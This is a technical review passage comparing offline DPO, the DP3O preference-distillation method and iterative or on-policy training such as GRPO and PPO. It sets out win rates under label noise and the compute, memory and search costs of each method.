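Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested the value of a separate reward model more directly. They used dialogues from Anthropic's dataset and simulated the true preferences with a reward model based on Mistral-7B. They then trained a second reward model, built on the same Pythia checkpoint as the policy, on the simulated labels. This second model matched the true preference probabilities more closely than the policy trained with DPO did,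 and was better at choosing the best and worst of up to 16 new answers. The DPO policy could also memorize randomly flipped labels, while the second reward model could not, which suggests that the reward model is less prone to learning noise.

Their method, DP3O, passes this knowledge to the policy without generating any answers. The separate model estimates the probability p̂ that the preferred answer really is better, and the policy trains towards a mixture of that estimate and the recorded label. With the estimate alone, the first step on a pair is

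β(p̂ − ½)(s₊ − s₋).

If the model rates A and B equally, p̂ is one half and the step is zero. DP3O therefore removes much of the noise from near-ties, but it cannot add C to a dataset that lacks it.

The table shows results for Pythia-2.8B. The win rate is an average over comparisons with the SFT model's answers and with the preferred answers in the dataset. In the last column, annotators' labels are wrong 45 per cent of the time.

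| Method | Win rate | Training time, hours | Win rate with 45% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 0.92 | 37.6 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 1.55 | 39.9 |
| Iterative DPO, after round 1 | 41.2 | – | 19.3 |
| Iterative DPO, after round 2 | 61.8 | – | 12.8 |
| Iterative DPO, after round 3 | 72.7 | 2.67 | 11.3 |

Iterative DPO generates new answers in each round and uses the separate model to label them. It ended 4.7 points ahead of DP3O, although Zhang, Zhou and Cai call the two comparable. DP3O closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO while using only the stored answers. So in this setting, better labels account for a substantial part of the gap, and the new answers or how iterative DPO selects pairs from them probably account for much of the rest. The simulated preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model, which the labeling model also assumed, so human preferences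 could be harder for it to learn.

In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, the same program marked stored and fresh answers in mathematics, and the same reward model scored both for instruction following. Offline DPO still achieved only about half the improvement that training on fresh answers did. Because the judge was the same, the benefit must have come from applying it to newer answers.

The evidence supports more than one cause. Offline DPO on human comparisons does worse partly because the policy is poor at predicting which answers people prefer, and a separate reward model can reduce this problem even with a fixed dataset. When answers can already be scored accurately, resampling still helps because the comparisons use new answers from the policy as it changes. The relative size of these effects is uncertain because none of these experiments varied the scoring method and the age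 of the answers independently in the same model.

The last column of the table also supports the feedback loop that Zhang, Basirat and Elliott propose, because it shows that training on fresh answers can amplify the judge's mistakes as well as its correct judgements. With 45 per cent wrong labels, iterative DPO got worse in every round and ended far below offline DPO. With 30 per cent wrong labels, it still improved over the rounds and reached 54.4 per cent, compared with 49.1 for offline DPO and 59.6 for DP3O.

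### What the methods cost

Most of these comparisons did not use equal compute for each method. Tang and colleagues matched the methods on KL divergence, and *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* matched them on the number of gradient steps in its main comparison. Neither counted the compute that the online method used to generate and score the extra answers.

The table lists what each method needs during training. A "judge" is either a reward model or a program.

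| Method | New answers | Models and programs needed | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | Policy | A good answer for each prompt |
| Offline DPO | None | Policy and reference policy | A preference for each stored pair |
| DP3O | None | As for offline DPO, after training a separate reward model | The same preferences |
| Semi-online or on-policy DPO | At intervals or for every update | Policy, reference policy, generating copy and judge | A judgement of every new answer |
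| GRPO | Usually for every update | Policy, generating copy and judge, plus a reference policy if there is a KL penalty | A judgement of every new answer |
| PPO | For every batch | As for GRPO, plus a value network | A judgement of every new answer |

Memory use depends on which models must be loaded at once. At 16 bits per parameter, each additional frozen model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes. PPO's value network takes more if it is equally large, because the trainer must also store its gradients and optimizer state. Offline DPO can avoid loading the reference policy during training by computing its log-probabilities for the stored answers beforehand. On-policy DPO cannot do this, because its answers are generated during training.

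Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 H200 graphics processors for training and 8 more to generate answers, or 16 when they combined the two tasks. Semi-online training makes generation easier to organize. If the generating model's weights change only every 100 updates, many machines can write answers in parallel without waiting for the trainer. The longer interval did not reduce accuracy in mathematics, so it seems to have little downside for such tasks.

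Sampling is more expensive for agents because each answer involves calls to outside services. When Zhou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter research agent with GRPO as a trial, they spent about $350 on web searches over 50 steps, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They estimate that searches for training two other agents cost more than $2,900 and $4,300, and list OffSeeker's search cost as zero.

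That zero excludes the cost of collecting the data. The questions in their dataset took an average of 11.2 tool calls to answer, so 33,000 stored sessions represent about 370,000 calls. If all of these were searches at their assumed price of one dollar per thousand, they would cost about 370 dollars, roughly as much as the GRPO trial. Counting the sessions they discarded and the attempts they used to build the DPO pairs would raise the total. However, other developers can reuse a stored dataset, and Zhou and colleagues released theirs.

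Offline training doesn't always require less sampling than on-policy training. CROCO's offline method generated 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts in each of seven languages, or nearly 9 million answers per model. The saving comes from generating the answers once, separately from training.

New samples need no further human labeling when a program can check them. For example, one reference answer per mathematics problem is enough to mark any number of attempts. A human preference, however, applies only to the two answers the annotator compared. When the policy generates new answers, the developer has to pay for more comparisons or rely on a reward model, whose mistakes affect every later round of training.
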